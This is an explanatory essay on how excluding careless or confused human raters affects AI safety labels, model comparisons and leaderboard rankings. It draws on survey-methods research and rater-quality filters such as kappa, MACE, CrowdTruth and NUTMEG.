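Another possibility is that the scores favour some groups' standards. An AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the replies, and the researchers checked it against two human experts on 50 of them, with 85% agreement. If GPT-4o-mini and the experts judge emotional awareness roughly as White liberals do, a model trained on White liberals' ratings will score well. The experiment can't rule out that Black participants would prefer the model trained on their own ratings, because people from the different groups didn't judge the finished models. The experiment is good evidence that a model changes depending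 on whose ratings a developer uses, but weaker evidence that one group's ratings make it better.

It also compares extremes, because each training set used ratings from only one group. The DICES removals changed the share of women by 4.4 percentage points, rather than 100. If the effect on a model is proportional to the change in share, a similar change would alter toxicity by about 0.15 percentage points, whereas training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered it by about 24. A check would have to remove most of a group before the demographic change alone noticeably affected a model like these.

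Removing disagreement had a much larger effect. Participants who rated the same reply disagreed about 85% of the time. When Ali and colleagues trained only on ratings that everyone agreed on, toxicity fell by only four points instead of 24. Much of this gap is probably due to having so little data left. But they also compared two methods that each leave one rating per reply. Using a randomly chosen rating lowered toxicity by about 15 points, while using the average of all the ratings lowered it by 23. The amount of data can't explain that difference, so the other raters' opinions evidently contained useful information, even when they conflicted.

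Much of that disagreement was between people in the same demographic group. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within each country, but the overall pattern was much the same in all five. The prompts were everyday requests such as travel advice, so countries might differ more on contested topics.

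A project can therefore keep its demographic balance and still lose a viewpoint. Suppose the 14 men removed from DICES had called every reply safe, while everyone else called 33% of them unsafe. Removing the 14 would have raised the overall figure from 29% to 33%. Replacing them with men who label like everyone else would restore the original balance of men and women but leave the figure at 33%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the 14 had read the conversations.

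## How does removing failures change the average label and the comparison of models?

In the example of the 14 men, exclusion raised the share of "unsafe" labels from 29% to 33%. A short formula gives the size of any such change. Count "unsafe" as 1 and "safe" as 0. Let f be the share of raters who fail the check, P the average label of those who pass, and F the average label of those who fail. The average of all the labels is (1 − f)P + fF, and after exclusion only P is left, so:

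change in the average = P − [(1 − f)P + fF] = f(P − F)

For the 14 men, who made up 11% of the pool, this gives 0.11 × (33 − 0), or just under four percentage points. Excluding raters changes the average a lot only if many fail and their labels are very different from everyone else's. If 5% of raters fail and they call 10 percentage points more replies unsafe than the others do, removing them lowers the average by half a percentage point.

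A project can calculate this change before deleting anything, since it has both sets of labels. But the formula can't show whether the new average is closer to the truth. As with the misread joke about paracetamol, that depends on how the raters who failed would have labelled the conversations if they had understood them.

### Three explanations for the same failures

Suppose a project wants to estimate what share of replies a population would call unsafe, and its 1,000 raters come from two groups. Group A has 800 raters, of whom 10% fail a check. Those who pass call 30% of replies unsafe. Group B has 200 raters, of whom 30% fail the check. Those who pass call 60% of replies unsafe.

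The check is failed by 140 raters, 80 from group A and 60 from group B. The project could keep their labels, delete them, or delete them and reweight, counting the remaining group B raters more heavily so that group B again makes up 20% of the total. The best choice depends on what the 140 raters were doing.

| What the raters who failed were doing | True figure | Keep everyone | Delete | Delete and reweight |
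|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping a coin | 36% | 37% | 34.9% | 36% |
| Always pressing "safe" | 36% | 30% | 34.9% | 36% |
| Reading carefully, with those in group B calling 80% unsafe | 37.2% | 37.2% | 34.9% | 36% |

*Share of replies labelled unsafe. In the first two rows, the raters who failed would have labelled like the rest of their group if they had been reading.*

No rule is best in all three rows. Deletion gives 34.9% in every row because it removes the 140 raters who failed. This is too low even when they were careless, because group B is stricter and deletion cuts its share of the pool from 20% to 16%. Reweighting corrects group B's share, but it assumes that the group B raters who failed have the same views as those who passed. In the last row, those who failed are stricter, so reweighting gives a figure about one point too low. Keeping everyone is exactly right in the last row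 but six points too low in the second.

The project would also struggle to tell the first and last rows apart, because their averages are almost the same (37% and 37.2%) when it keeps everyone. Breaking the failures down by group would help, since coin-flippers would call about half of replies unsafe in both groups, while the careful readers call 30% unsafe in group A and 80% in group B. But careless group B raters who tended to press "unsafe" could also produce the 80%.

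Raters who choose "safe" or "unsafe" at random, with equal odds, pull the average towards 50%, so they distort it most when unsafe replies are rare. If careful raters call 5% of replies unsafe and 14% of the pool answers at random, the overall figure is 11.3%, more than double the careful raters' figure. On contested conversations, where careful raters split evenly, the same random answers hardly change the average. Excluding these raters therefore improves the average least on the conversations where losing a group's views could matter most.

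### Keeping and deleting inattentive people in surveys

Inattentive people don't necessarily answer at random. Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues (2019), in *Paying Attention to Inattentive Survey Respondents*, put three instructed-answer items in an online survey of Californian adults. People who failed knew less about politics, reported taking part in it less and had weaker opinions on policy, even after the researchers accounted for demographic differences. Removing these people raises the survey's estimates of political activity. If they really are less active and more moderate, removing them makes the public look more engaged and more polarised than it is.

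Another part of the survey suggested that many of the people who failed the checks were just rushing. It used a list experiment, in which people say how many organisations on a list they support, but not which ones. Some people get a list with an extra organisation, and the difference between the two groups' average counts estimates support for that organisation. Everyone saw two lists, with an anti-immigration group added to one or the other. Among people who passed the checks, estimated support for one such group was 36% from the first list and 25% from the second. Among those who failed, the estimates were about zero and 60%.

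The figures for people who failed are imprecise because there were fewer of them, but support can't plausibly jump from zero to 60% between two questions. Many of them apparently gave the same number for both lists. Errors like this don't cancel out as the sample grows. Alvarez and colleagues concluded that ignoring inattention gives a biased picture of political attitudes and behaviour. They also warned that simply deleting inattentive people can make a sample unrepresentative.

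Comparing survey answers with official records is a more direct test. Li and Alvarez did this for 6,952 registered voters in Orange County, California (Li, 2022, *Three Essays on Survey Methods and Their Applications to Measuring Political Behavior*). Of these voters, 15% failed an instructed-answer item and 45% failed a screener. Among those who failed the instructed-answer item, 18.4% misreported whether they had voted in the 2018 primary, compared with 12.9% of those who passed. Actual turnout, according to the records, was also eight percentage points lower among those who failed.

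Deleting them therefore had two opposite effects. If every misreport was a false claim to have voted, deletion removes about 0.8 percentage points of exaggeration under the formula (15% of the 5.5-point gap in misreporting). But it also raises the actual turnout of the remaining people by about 1.2 points (15% of eight), so the estimate gets slightly worse. Li found that deletion did not reduce bias in the turnout estimates for the six elections in the study.

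The result was different when the survey asked whether people had voted by mail or in person. People who failed the checks also made more mistakes on this question, but according to the records, they had voted by mail about as often as everyone else. Removing their answers made the estimates more accurate for every election except 2012. The survey, the people and the checks were the same, so the best way to treat failures depended on the question.

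The sample was only 1.3% of the voters the researchers emailed, so the size of these effects may not carry over to paid raters. But the same reasoning applies to safety labels. Deleting the labels of raters who fail is fairly safe if they would be as strict as the others when reading properly, and risky if they would be stricter or more lenient. Li could look up who had voted, but there is no official record of how a careless rater would have judged a reply after reading the conversation properly.

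Removing failures can change the results for small groups much more than the overall average, because careless clicks distort those groups most. Blatte and Schaffner (2026), in *Surviving the screens*, tested this on the 2022 American election survey in which people claiming a minority identity contradicted themselves more often. The polling company had already cleaned the data from its 60,000 respondents. Removing those who still contradicted themselves, for example by supporting both more and fewer police, hardly changed the overall vote estimates. But 240 of the 839 people who said they were transgender had contradicted themselves, and removing them widened Joe Biden's 2020 lead over Donald Trump in that group from 59 points to 69.

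Among respondents who ticked "transgender" and contradicted themselves on both police and abortion, 45% of those who reported voting said they had chosen Trump, compared with 18% of those who never contradicted themselves. Random clicking would produce a figure near 50%, and so would voters who ticked "transgender" by mistake and then answered the voting question truthfully. Deleting either group makes the estimate for transgender voters more accurate. But some of the 240 were probably transgender people who were briefly inattentive, and deletion removes their votes too.

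### When the model affects who fails

Developers may care more about which of two models gets more unsafe labels than about the exact share. Careless raters do less harm to this comparison if they are equally common for both models. Suppose careful raters call 30% of model A's replies unsafe and 40% of model B's. If 14% of raters choose labels by coin flip for both models, the figures become 32.8% and 41.4%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.6, but B still looks worse.

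Raters will fail more often on replies from a model that writes less clearly. When a user asks about combining two medicines, model A might reply, "No, don't take both", while model B gives the same advice in the fourth paragraph of a long explanation of liver enzymes. More raters will fail a comprehension question about B's reply, so whether a rater passes depends partly on the model the project is testing.

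Applying the earlier formula to each model shows what exclusion does to the gap between them:

change in the gap (B − A) = f_B(P_B − F_B) − f_A(P_A − F_A)

Suppose 5% of raters fail the comprehension check on model A and 25% fail it on model B. Raters who pass label 30% of A's replies and 40% of B's unsafe. If those who fail always choose "safe", the unsafe rates across all raters are 28.5% for A and 30% for B, so the models look almost equally safe. If they always choose "unsafe", the rates are 33.5% for A and 55% for B, so B looks much worse. Removing the failures gives a gap of 10 points in both cases.

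The ten-point figure comes from comparing different groups of raters. The 95% who understood model A judge A, while only the 75% who understood model B judge B. If weaker readers are also stricter, deletion gives B a more lenient set of judges than A.

The same problem can occur without human raters. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) discusses a bias test that measures the share of a language model's answers that rely on stereotypes. The paper points out that if training also changes which questions the model answers, the shares before and after training come from different sets of questions. The researchers dropped that comparison because more careful reporting couldn't fix the problem.

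### When deletion is harmless

Social scientists face this problem when they show people different texts and then check whether they understood. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations that had removed people based on such checks. They worked out that removal is harmless if which text a person sees doesn't affect whether that person passes. A check given before the text meets this condition. The comparison is then fair, but it describes only the kind of people who pass.

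In labelling, an instructed-answer item at the start of a session would qualify. One given an hour later might not, if some raters have spent that hour reading model B's lectures and are more tired than those who read model A's replies. Mixing both models' replies in every rater's queue would help prevent this.

If raters are assigned to models at random and failure rates clearly differ, the condition doesn't hold. Equal failure rates don't prove that it holds, because different people may fail with each model. Aronow and colleagues prove this with an example that also works for AI models. Suppose model A writes in slang and model B writes in legal prose. A third of raters misunderstand only the slang and would call both models' replies unsafe. Another third misunderstand only the legal prose, and the last third understand both. The last two groups would call both models' replies safe.

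Each rater would give both models the same label, so the models don't really differ, and each has a failure rate of one third. But deletion removes the strict raters' labels for model A and keeps them for model B. As a result, none of A's remaining labels are "unsafe", compared with half of B's.

Aronow and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated a 2013 survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino. Americans read an invented story about an Al Qaeda weapons laboratory in Syria. In the story, a nuclear strike was 90% effective and a conventional strike was 90%, 70% or 45% effective. The original researchers then asked whether the story had described nuclear weapons as equally effective, moderately more effective or much more effective, and removed people who answered incorrectly. Among those who remained, support for a nuclear strike rose steadily as the conventional strike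 became less effective.

The replication kept all of its roughly 2,700 participants, and this time support for using nuclear weapons was practically the same whether the conventional strike was 70% or 45% effective. Some people who read the 70% version had answered that nuclear weapons were "much more effective", which counted as a failure. That answer is arguably an opinion about whether 20 points is a big difference, and it seems to have influenced how they felt about using nuclear weapons. Deleting these people's responses made the public look more reluctant to use such weapons than the full sample was.

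Two of the conditions had similar failure rates, 6.4% and 7.5%, but different kinds of people failed in each. After the researchers weighted the sample to match the original one, women made up 24.9% of the people who failed in one condition and 63.7% in the other. These percentages are rough because probably only about 35 to 40 people failed in each condition, but the gap is large. The people who failed also differed in party, religion, region and race.

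### How wrong could the comparison be?

Even when the check depends on the text, researchers can calculate upper and lower bounds on the right answer for people who would pass with every version. In the example with models A and B, those people are the raters who would understand both. Aronow and colleagues derived the formulas for these bounds.

Suppose one random group of raters judges A and another judges B. Out of every 100 people, 95 would understand A and 75 would understand B. Since 5 would misunderstand A and 25 would misunderstand B, at most 30 would misunderstand at least one, and at least 70 would understand both. The range is widest when exactly 70 would understand both.

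Of the 95 raters who understood model A, 28.5 called its reply unsafe. Up to 25 of the 95 would have misunderstood model B, but nobody knows which ones. The share of the other 70 who called A's reply unsafe could be anywhere from 5% (3.5 raters), if all 25 called it unsafe, to 40.7% (28.5 raters), if all 25 called it safe.

Model B's figure is less uncertain. Of the 75 raters who understand B, 30 call its reply unsafe, and at most five of the 75 would have misunderstood A. Removing five raters would leave an unsafe rate between 35.7% (25 out of 70), if all five had called B's reply unsafe, and 42.9% (30 out of 70), if all five had called it safe.

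The difference, B minus A, is therefore between −5 points (35.7 − 40.7) and +38 points (42.9 − 5), so model B could be slightly safer than A or much less safe. The 10-point gap after deletion is one of many possible values in this range, which doesn't yet include the uncertainty from having a limited number of raters.

| Fail on model A | Fail on model B | Possible difference (B − A) |
|---|---|---|
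| 2% | 2% | +8 to +12 points |
| 5% | 5% | +5 to +16 points |
| 5% | 25% | −5 to +38 points |
| 25% | 25% | −35 to +60 points |

*Range for raters who would understand both models, if those who pass call 30% of A's replies and 40% of B's unsafe.*

The range is narrow when hardly anyone fails. When the failure rate is 25% on both models, the range is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from the data about the people who understand both, even though the rates are equal. In the nuclear weapons replication, the ranges for the conditions overlapped, so Aronow and colleagues couldn't fully tell the conditions apart for this group.

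It can help to assume that everyone who understands model B would also understand model A. The raters who understand both are then the 75 who understand B. They call 40% of B's replies unsafe and between 11% and 38% of A's, so B's rate is 2 to 29 points higher, which makes B at least slightly worse. The assumption is believable if B gives the same advice as A in a more long-winded way, but not if A writes in slang and B in legal prose.

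In *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, Nakamura and Imai (2026) use three checks to get a single estimate of the effect on people who understood. Each check can misclassify people, but those who understood must be more likely to pass it than those who didn't. The researchers use the pattern of passes and failures across the three checks to estimate the share of people who understood. They then divide the difference between the two full groups by that share. For example, if the groups differ by six points and 80% of people understood, the estimated effect is 7.5 points.

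The method can show that a strict rule removes too many people. Nakamura and Imai applied it to an experiment in which people read tips for spotting false news and then answered three questions about them. About 82% got each question right on the first try, but only 66% got all three. Nakamura and Imai estimated that more than 66% had understood the tips, so requiring three correct answers would exclude some who had.

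Comparing two AI models this way would require stronger assumptions. First, people who would misunderstand both models must label them the same on average. They might not, for example if a long reply looks more dangerous. Second, one model must be at least as easy as the other for every rater to understand. The estimate then covers everyone who understands the easier model, including people confused by the harder one. Third, among raters with the same recorded characteristics who all understood the conversation, or all misunderstood it, passing one check must not make passing another more likely. Limited English could break this assumption by making a rater likely to fail both of two wordy checks, and the method could then count trouble with the questions as trouble with the conversation.

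### Giving both models to the same raters

The bounds are wide because separate groups judge the two models, so nobody knows whether a rater who understood A would also have understood B. A labelling project can find out by giving both models' replies to every rater, with a comprehension question about each. It can then compare the labels of raters who understood both.

Suppose 1,000 raters do this, with the same failure rates as before, and 720 understand both replies. Of those 720 raters, 252 (35%) call model A's reply unsafe and 288 (40%) call model B's unsafe. The gap is five points, half the gap found after deletion when separate groups judged the models. Model A had looked safer partly because most of the raters who understood only A found its reply safe.

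To get this result, the project has to delete both labels from any rater who misunderstood either reply. Deleting only the label for the failed question keeps more labels, but it makes the comparison less fair because it brings back the original problem of different people judging each model.

The design works only if there is no carry-over, meaning that judging one reply doesn't affect how a rater judges the other. A rater who has just read "No, don't take both" from model A will find it easier to spot the same advice in model B's lecture. Randomising the order prevents one model from always coming second, but it doesn't remove the effect. The project can test for carry-over by comparing raters who saw B first with those who saw it second. If 25% of the first group fail on B and only 10% of the second, reading A has helped the second group understand B. The project could then compare the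 models using only the first reply each rater saw, but this would compare separate groups of raters, which brings back the wide bounds.

Even without carry-over, the result excludes the 280 raters who misunderstood at least one reply. If model B's main fault is that it confuses people, this comparison hides it. Aronow and colleagues recommend focusing on the difference with everyone included, which counts confusion as part of a text's effect. That suits a developer measuring effects on readers, but not one who wants to know which model breaks a written policy more often.

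### Leaderboards

A rater giving a preference label sees both replies, but may choose the wrong one after misreading either. A comprehension check will therefore remove more comparisons involving the less clear model. The remaining comparisons show how that model performs with people who can understand its replies.

Public leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry formula to turn thousands of such choices into a ranking, and a few votes can decide first place. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models' scores, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare replies from two models, changed which model ranked first.

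Changing the top-ranked model on MT-bench required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues suggest that this ranking was harder to change because MT-bench used expert raters and carefully designed questions. Keeping careless votes can also distort a ranking. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random choices moved models by up to five places.

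The two Chatbot Arena votes were a worst case. The top two models, both versions of GPT-4, had very similar scores, and removing two random votes would almost certainly have changed nothing. But quality filters don't remove votes at random. In both of these votes, the second-place model had lost to one ranked 43rd or 45th, and an AI judge described the choices as atypical. An agreement-based filter could penalise both voters for this, whether they clicked the wrong button or preferred the weaker model's reply.

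## Can a rater's pattern of labels tell misunderstanding from disagreement?

An agreement-based filter can't distinguish a wrong click from an unusual preference in a single vote, but dozens or hundreds of labels from the same person provide more evidence. Researchers often filter raters this way because it needs only the labels they already have. They hope that carelessness and misreading leave a different pattern from honest disagreement.

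### How the filters score a rater

Suppose 100 raters label the same 100 conversations, and most of them mark the same 30 replies unsafe. One rater marks those 30 unsafe, plus 20 more in which the AI changed the subject instead of challenging a nasty remark. Another mistakenly rates the user's message instead of the reply. The user's message is harmful in 60 of the conversations, and harmful messages are equally common among those with safe and unsafe replies. Two more raters don't read anything. One flips a coin and the other always presses "safe".

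| Rater | Marked unsafe | Agreement with a typical rater | Kappa | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 30 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Objects to changes of subject | 50 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Judges the user's message | 60 | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | About 50 | About 50% | About 0 | About 0 |
| Always presses "safe" | 0 | 70% | 0 | 0 |

*Scores for five invented raters. The last column assumes that MACE takes the typical rater's labels as the true ones and ignores the model's starting assumptions about raters.*

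Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a rater who always presses "safe" scores 0, even though their 70% agreement looks respectable. A rater who read every conversation but judged the wrong part of it also scores 0.

A filter scores each rater by their average kappa with all the others, so the score also depends on how many raters share their view. If 15 of the 100 raters object to changes of subject and the other 85 are typical, the objectors average 0.66 and the typical raters 0.94. Removing the lowest-scoring 15% would remove exactly the 15 objectors. If 85 raters objected and 15 accepted changes of subject, the same rule would remove the 15 who accepted them.

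CrowdTruth is designed to be fairer to people who disagree about difficult items. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (2018) describes the aim as preventing bad raters from making clear items look ambiguous, without penalizing good raters when an item really is ambiguous. A rater's quality score gives more weight to agreement on clear items and to agreement with high-scoring raters. Since each score depends on the others, the program recalculates them all until they settle.

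*Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) gives the example of an item on which 19 raters choose one label and the twentieth chooses another. CrowdTruth's measure of agreement with the pooled label, which runs from 0 to 1, gives the dissenter 0 and the others 0.998. If the raters split ten to ten, everyone scores 0.67, and the item counts for less. This protects raters who disagree about something that many others also find doubtful. But it heavily penalises a rater who alone recognises a coded insult, because everyone else's agreement makes the item look clear.

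Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, started from the problem of raters who choose bad labels to maximise their pay. They call the probability that a rater gives the true label the rater's competence, θ. With θ and the rater's careless habit, such as mostly pressing "safe", the model gives the probability of any particular label:

P(label) = θ × (1 if the label is true, otherwise 0) + (1 − θ) × (how often the rater's habit produces that label)

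The program looks for the combination of true answers, competences and habits that best explains the labels.

In MACE, a rater who is paying attention always gives the true label. This deliberate simplification means the model cannot represent a careful rater who disagrees. The rater who objects to changes of subject marked all 30 unsafe replies "unsafe", but also 20 of the 70 safe ones. The best fit is a competence of 0.71 and a habit of always pressing "unsafe" when inattentive. MACE would therefore represent someone who applies a consistent principle as a person who stops paying attention 29% of the time.

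### Testing the filters on raters known to be careless

To test a filter, researchers need data in which someone has already identified the careless raters and kept their labels. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets and could use only two. For many of the others, there was no record of careless raters or the data had been lost, and in three, only one person had been removed. One usable dataset was the 350-conversation part of DICES, where the original researchers had removed 19 of the 123 raters. The other was a survey in which 207 Mechanical Turk workers used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experiences of the work. The original researchers had flagged 40 of those workers.

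Fleisig and colleagues scored everyone with kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE, removed more and more of the lowest scorers, and compared the results with removing people at random. They first counted how many people each filter classified correctly as careless or genuine. Removing nobody treats everyone as genuine, which is correct for 85% of people on DICES (104 of 123) and 81% on the survey (167 of 207). Each careless person removed adds one correct classification and each genuine person removed subtracts one, so a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are careless.

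On DICES, kappa and MACE achieved this when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and worked best at 2% to 4%, or about two to five people. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody. On the survey, no filter ever did better. At every cutoff, at least half of the people removed were ones the original researchers had considered genuine.

Fleisig and colleagues measured how these mistakes affected the labels by comparing, for each item, the average answer of the people who remained with the average answer of the genuine ones. On the survey, the difference hardly changed until a filter had removed about 5% of people, and then it grew. On DICES, it grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other filters. They concluded that it was best to remove fewer than 5%. Even if every removal were correct, that would leave at least 13 of the 19 careless raters in DICES and at least 30 of the 40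 in the survey.

The filters also reduced the variety of the labels. Fleisig and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers are evenly spread. With two possible labels, a 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit and a 90–10 split has 0.47. Entropy generally fell as the filters removed more people, and fell fastest with CrowdTruth. Removing people at random didn't have this effect, so having fewer raters doesn't explain the loss.

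Fleisig and colleagues then replaced the real careless raters with artificial ones to test what the filters could detect. All three filters were good at finding raters who answered at random. Raters who always gave the dataset's most common answer were much harder to find. On DICES, MACE identified them perfectly, while kappa and CrowdTruth did poorly. On the survey, all three filters did worse than removing nobody. Most of the survey's questions had the same most common answer, so MACE scored a rater who always chose it as perfectly competent.

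It is a little odd that kappa failed this test, since a rater who never changes their answer should score 0. Part of the reason may be that two such raters agree 100% of the time, which is also the agreement expected by chance. The formula then divides zero by zero, and the program has to handle an undefined result.

Real careless raters were more like the second kind. Most had scores and answer entropy indistinguishable from those of genuine raters. The ones who stood out had unusually low entropy because they kept giving the same answer. The filters treat erratic answers as a sign of carelessness, but in these data the erratic raters were more often genuine.

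This finding is partly circular. The DICES team had looked for raters who gave every conversation the same label, so it isn't surprising that some of the people they removed had repetitive answers. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023) report in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* that raters were also flagged for often calling conversations nonsensical, a reason the published DICES paper doesn't mention. The comprehension question therefore seems to have counted towards removal, and some of the "careless" raters may simply have admitted to being confused. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that these classifications could be wrong. Their evidence that the filters remove different people than a manual review would is stronger than their evidence about how careless raters behave.

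Still, the test with fixed answers doesn't depend on the manual review, and it matters for safety labels. According to Wang and colleagues, most raters called the reply safe in 76% of the DICES conversations. A rater who always pressed "safe" without reading would therefore agree with the majority 76% of the time, and even more often on an ordinary dataset, where nearly every reply is harmless.

### Separate answers for separate groups

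The most obvious change to MACE is to drop its assumption that each item has one true answer. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this by giving each group of raters its own true answer for each item. A young rater who disagrees with older raters no longer looks careless if other young raters give the same label. The model still treats a rater who disagrees with their own group's answer as careless.

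They tested this on 150 simulated raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Five raters labeled each of 500 items, choosing between two possible labels. The researchers varied how often the groups truly disagreed and how many labels were careless. MACE and the other standard methods recovered the majority's answers well, but did worse on the minority's as disagreement became more common. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' answers. Its estimates of how careful each rater was correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

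NUTMEG needs enough people from each group to label each item. With 45 of the 150 raters in the minority, it recovered the minority's answers with 92% accuracy from five labels per item. With only 15 in the minority, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to do as well, because when a group makes up 10% of the raters and each item has five labels, about 59% of the items get no label from that group.

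NUTMEG also gave inaccurate estimates of how often the groups disagreed when the true rate was very low or very high. When the groups almost always agreed, it overestimated disagreement because a single stray label could look like a difference between groups. A project that used NUTMEG to compare men and women might therefore find differences where there were almost none.

The simulation favoured NUTMEG because careful members of a group always gave the same answer, as NUTMEG assumes. In real groups, careful members sometimes disagree. Ivey and colleagues used NUTMEG's answers to train language models to predict how different groups would rate texts for politeness and offensiveness. The predictions improved for politeness but not significantly for offensiveness, which is closer to a safety label. The researchers read the texts and found most of them highly subjective. For example, some people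 might be offended by an encouraging remark that contained a swear word, while others might excuse an unkind remark if it seemed sarcastic.

Giving each group its own answer also doesn't distinguish a shared view from a shared misunderstanding. Suppose most second-language raters took the sarcastic reply about cold remedies literally. If a project grouped raters by first language, NUTMEG could record "unsafe" as the second-language group's true answer, although many of those raters would have changed their label once someone explained the joke. A native speaker who understood the joke and objected to it could still look careless.

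*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups raters by how much they agree with one another instead of by demographics. The raters in a group could share a view despite differing in age or ethnicity, or they could all have judged the user's message by mistake.

Something like this may have happened with a well-known set of ratings of news summaries. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared three experts and five crowdworkers who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The crowdworkers agreed with one another fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61 to 0.63 between one crowdworker's ratings and the average of the other four. But the crowdworkers' average ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (0.07 at most).

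The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article, but hardly at all with which of 16 computer systems had summarised it. They may have been judging the articles instead of the summaries, which would be the same kind of mistake as judging the user instead of the AI. Narayanan doesn't identify the cause, and the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, also saw one another's scores before rating a second time. Checking only whether the crowdworkers agreed with one another would have revealed little wrong.

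### Learning each rater's rule

A more informative method is to find what the conversations a rater marks unsafe have in common. Oesterling and colleagues call the result an Annotator Policy Model. They first used a language model to list features that might matter for safety, such as weapons, false claims, or the AI asking a follow-up question. Another language model marked which features each DICES conversation contained. A program then searched for a short rule that reproduced each rater's labels.

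The rule treats a conversation as safe unless it contains certain features or combinations of them. For example, it might classify a conversation as unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the AI changes the subject. The features are meant to be facts about the text, so that differences between rules come from how raters judge those facts.

Oesterling and colleagues tested the method on language models acting as raters. They told one copy of GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the learned rules correctly reflected the difference. The rules also predicted 71% to 80% of the safety labels from five ordinary language models on one dataset's held-out conversations, and slightly more in some cases. But the rules identified only 47% to 78% of the replies those models had called unsafe, so a rule can miss much of what a rater objects to.

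They also edited conversations to remove the features a rule relied on. In most cases, the language model's new label matched the one the rule predicted.

The researchers compared each human rater's rule with one learned from the expert labels. From this comparison, they identified the raters who had judged the user's message instead of the AI's reply, and they classed this as a misunderstanding of the task.

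The comparison also picked out raters who had judged the reply but held it to a stricter standard than the experts did. Some objected to deflection, when the AI changed the subject without challenging the user. Others objected when the AI asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, which could encourage the user to continue. Oesterling and colleagues treated both cases as gaps in the policy.

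In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The AI later talked warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Raters could disagree about that reply even if they all understood the conversation. Better training could help a rater who judged the wrong message, but the people who write the policy have to decide whether an AI should correct someone who thinks the Earth is flat.

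### Does the rule show that a rater misunderstood?

This method treats a rater's departure from the experts' rule as evidence of misunderstanding. The raters who judged the user and those who objected to deflection both departed from that rule. The researchers decided which group had made a mistake, and they acknowledge that their models show "which annotators disagree on what, but not why".

A DICES conversation quoted by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell misunderstanding from disagreement. A user worried that cheap housekeepers were illegal immigrants who would steal, then mocked the way foreigners speak. The AI replied that this wouldn't be a problem, because people were getting better at translating. Of the raters, 49% called it unsafe and 43% called it safe. A rater who mistakenly judged the user instead of the AI would choose "unsafe", and so would a rater who thought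 the AI should have objected to the racism.

Other conversations could separate these raters:

| User's message | AI's reply | Judges only the user | Judges the whole conversation | Wants racism challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | Condemns the racism | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Racist | Changes the subject | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless | Gives dangerous advice | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

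*Labels expected from three kinds of rater.*

The second row can't be used to tell the raters apart, and it may be the most common of the three in DICES. Oesterling and colleagues say the AI often gave friendly, non-committal replies, asking questions or expressing confusion instead of refusing. If harmful users nearly always get such replies, a program could wrongly infer that a rater objects to racist users when the rater objects to an AI that doesn't challenge racism. Before concluding that someone judged the wrong message, a project should check how they labelled conversations in which the AI firmly condemned what the user said.

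Telling misunderstanding from disagreement this way requires many labels from the same person. If one conversation in ten helps distinguish the two, a DICES rater, who labels 350 conversations, will have judged about 35 such conversations. Someone who labels six, the average in PrivacyAlign, has a 53% chance of seeing none. Even 350 labels won't expose an occasional slip, because a rater who once missed the word "No" leaves only one odd label, which is too little to reveal a pattern.

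Two groups of raters can also end up with different rules even when they judge conversations the same way. Oesterling and colleagues found that some rules that appeared in only one group's model were just another way of describing conversations on which both groups agreed. A project team therefore needs to check the labels behind a rule before treating it as evidence of a different view.

A rater who clearly judged the user may still have understood the instructions. The DICES screen highlighted the AI's last reply, but the paper by Aroyo and colleagues describes the safety questions as asking whether "the conversation" contained harmful content or unfair bias. In slides by Aroyo and colleagues, the same questions are about the AI's last reply. If raters saw the paper's wording, it was reasonable for them to judge the whole conversation.

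The distinction affects what the project should do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) suggests feedback, retraining or filtering when raters don't follow the instructions, but better instructions or a better set of labels when the instructions are ambiguous. Filtering out the raters who judged the whole conversation would be a mistake if they had been asked to judge all of it.

Raters can sometimes explain their labels. When raters in *ToxiREX* (2026) reviewed their disagreements over toxic comments, they found that many weren't real disagreements and that most of the rest came from different but valid interpretations, a distinction the labels alone could not have shown.

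### Where the experts and the raters differ

Using the experts' rule as the standard is especially awkward in DICES, because the experts and the majority of raters disagreed on 119 of the 350 conversations. Wang and colleagues give the breakdown after the removal of the 19 raters:

| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of raters: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Majority of raters: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

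*Expert and majority labels in DICES, as shares of the 350 conversations.*

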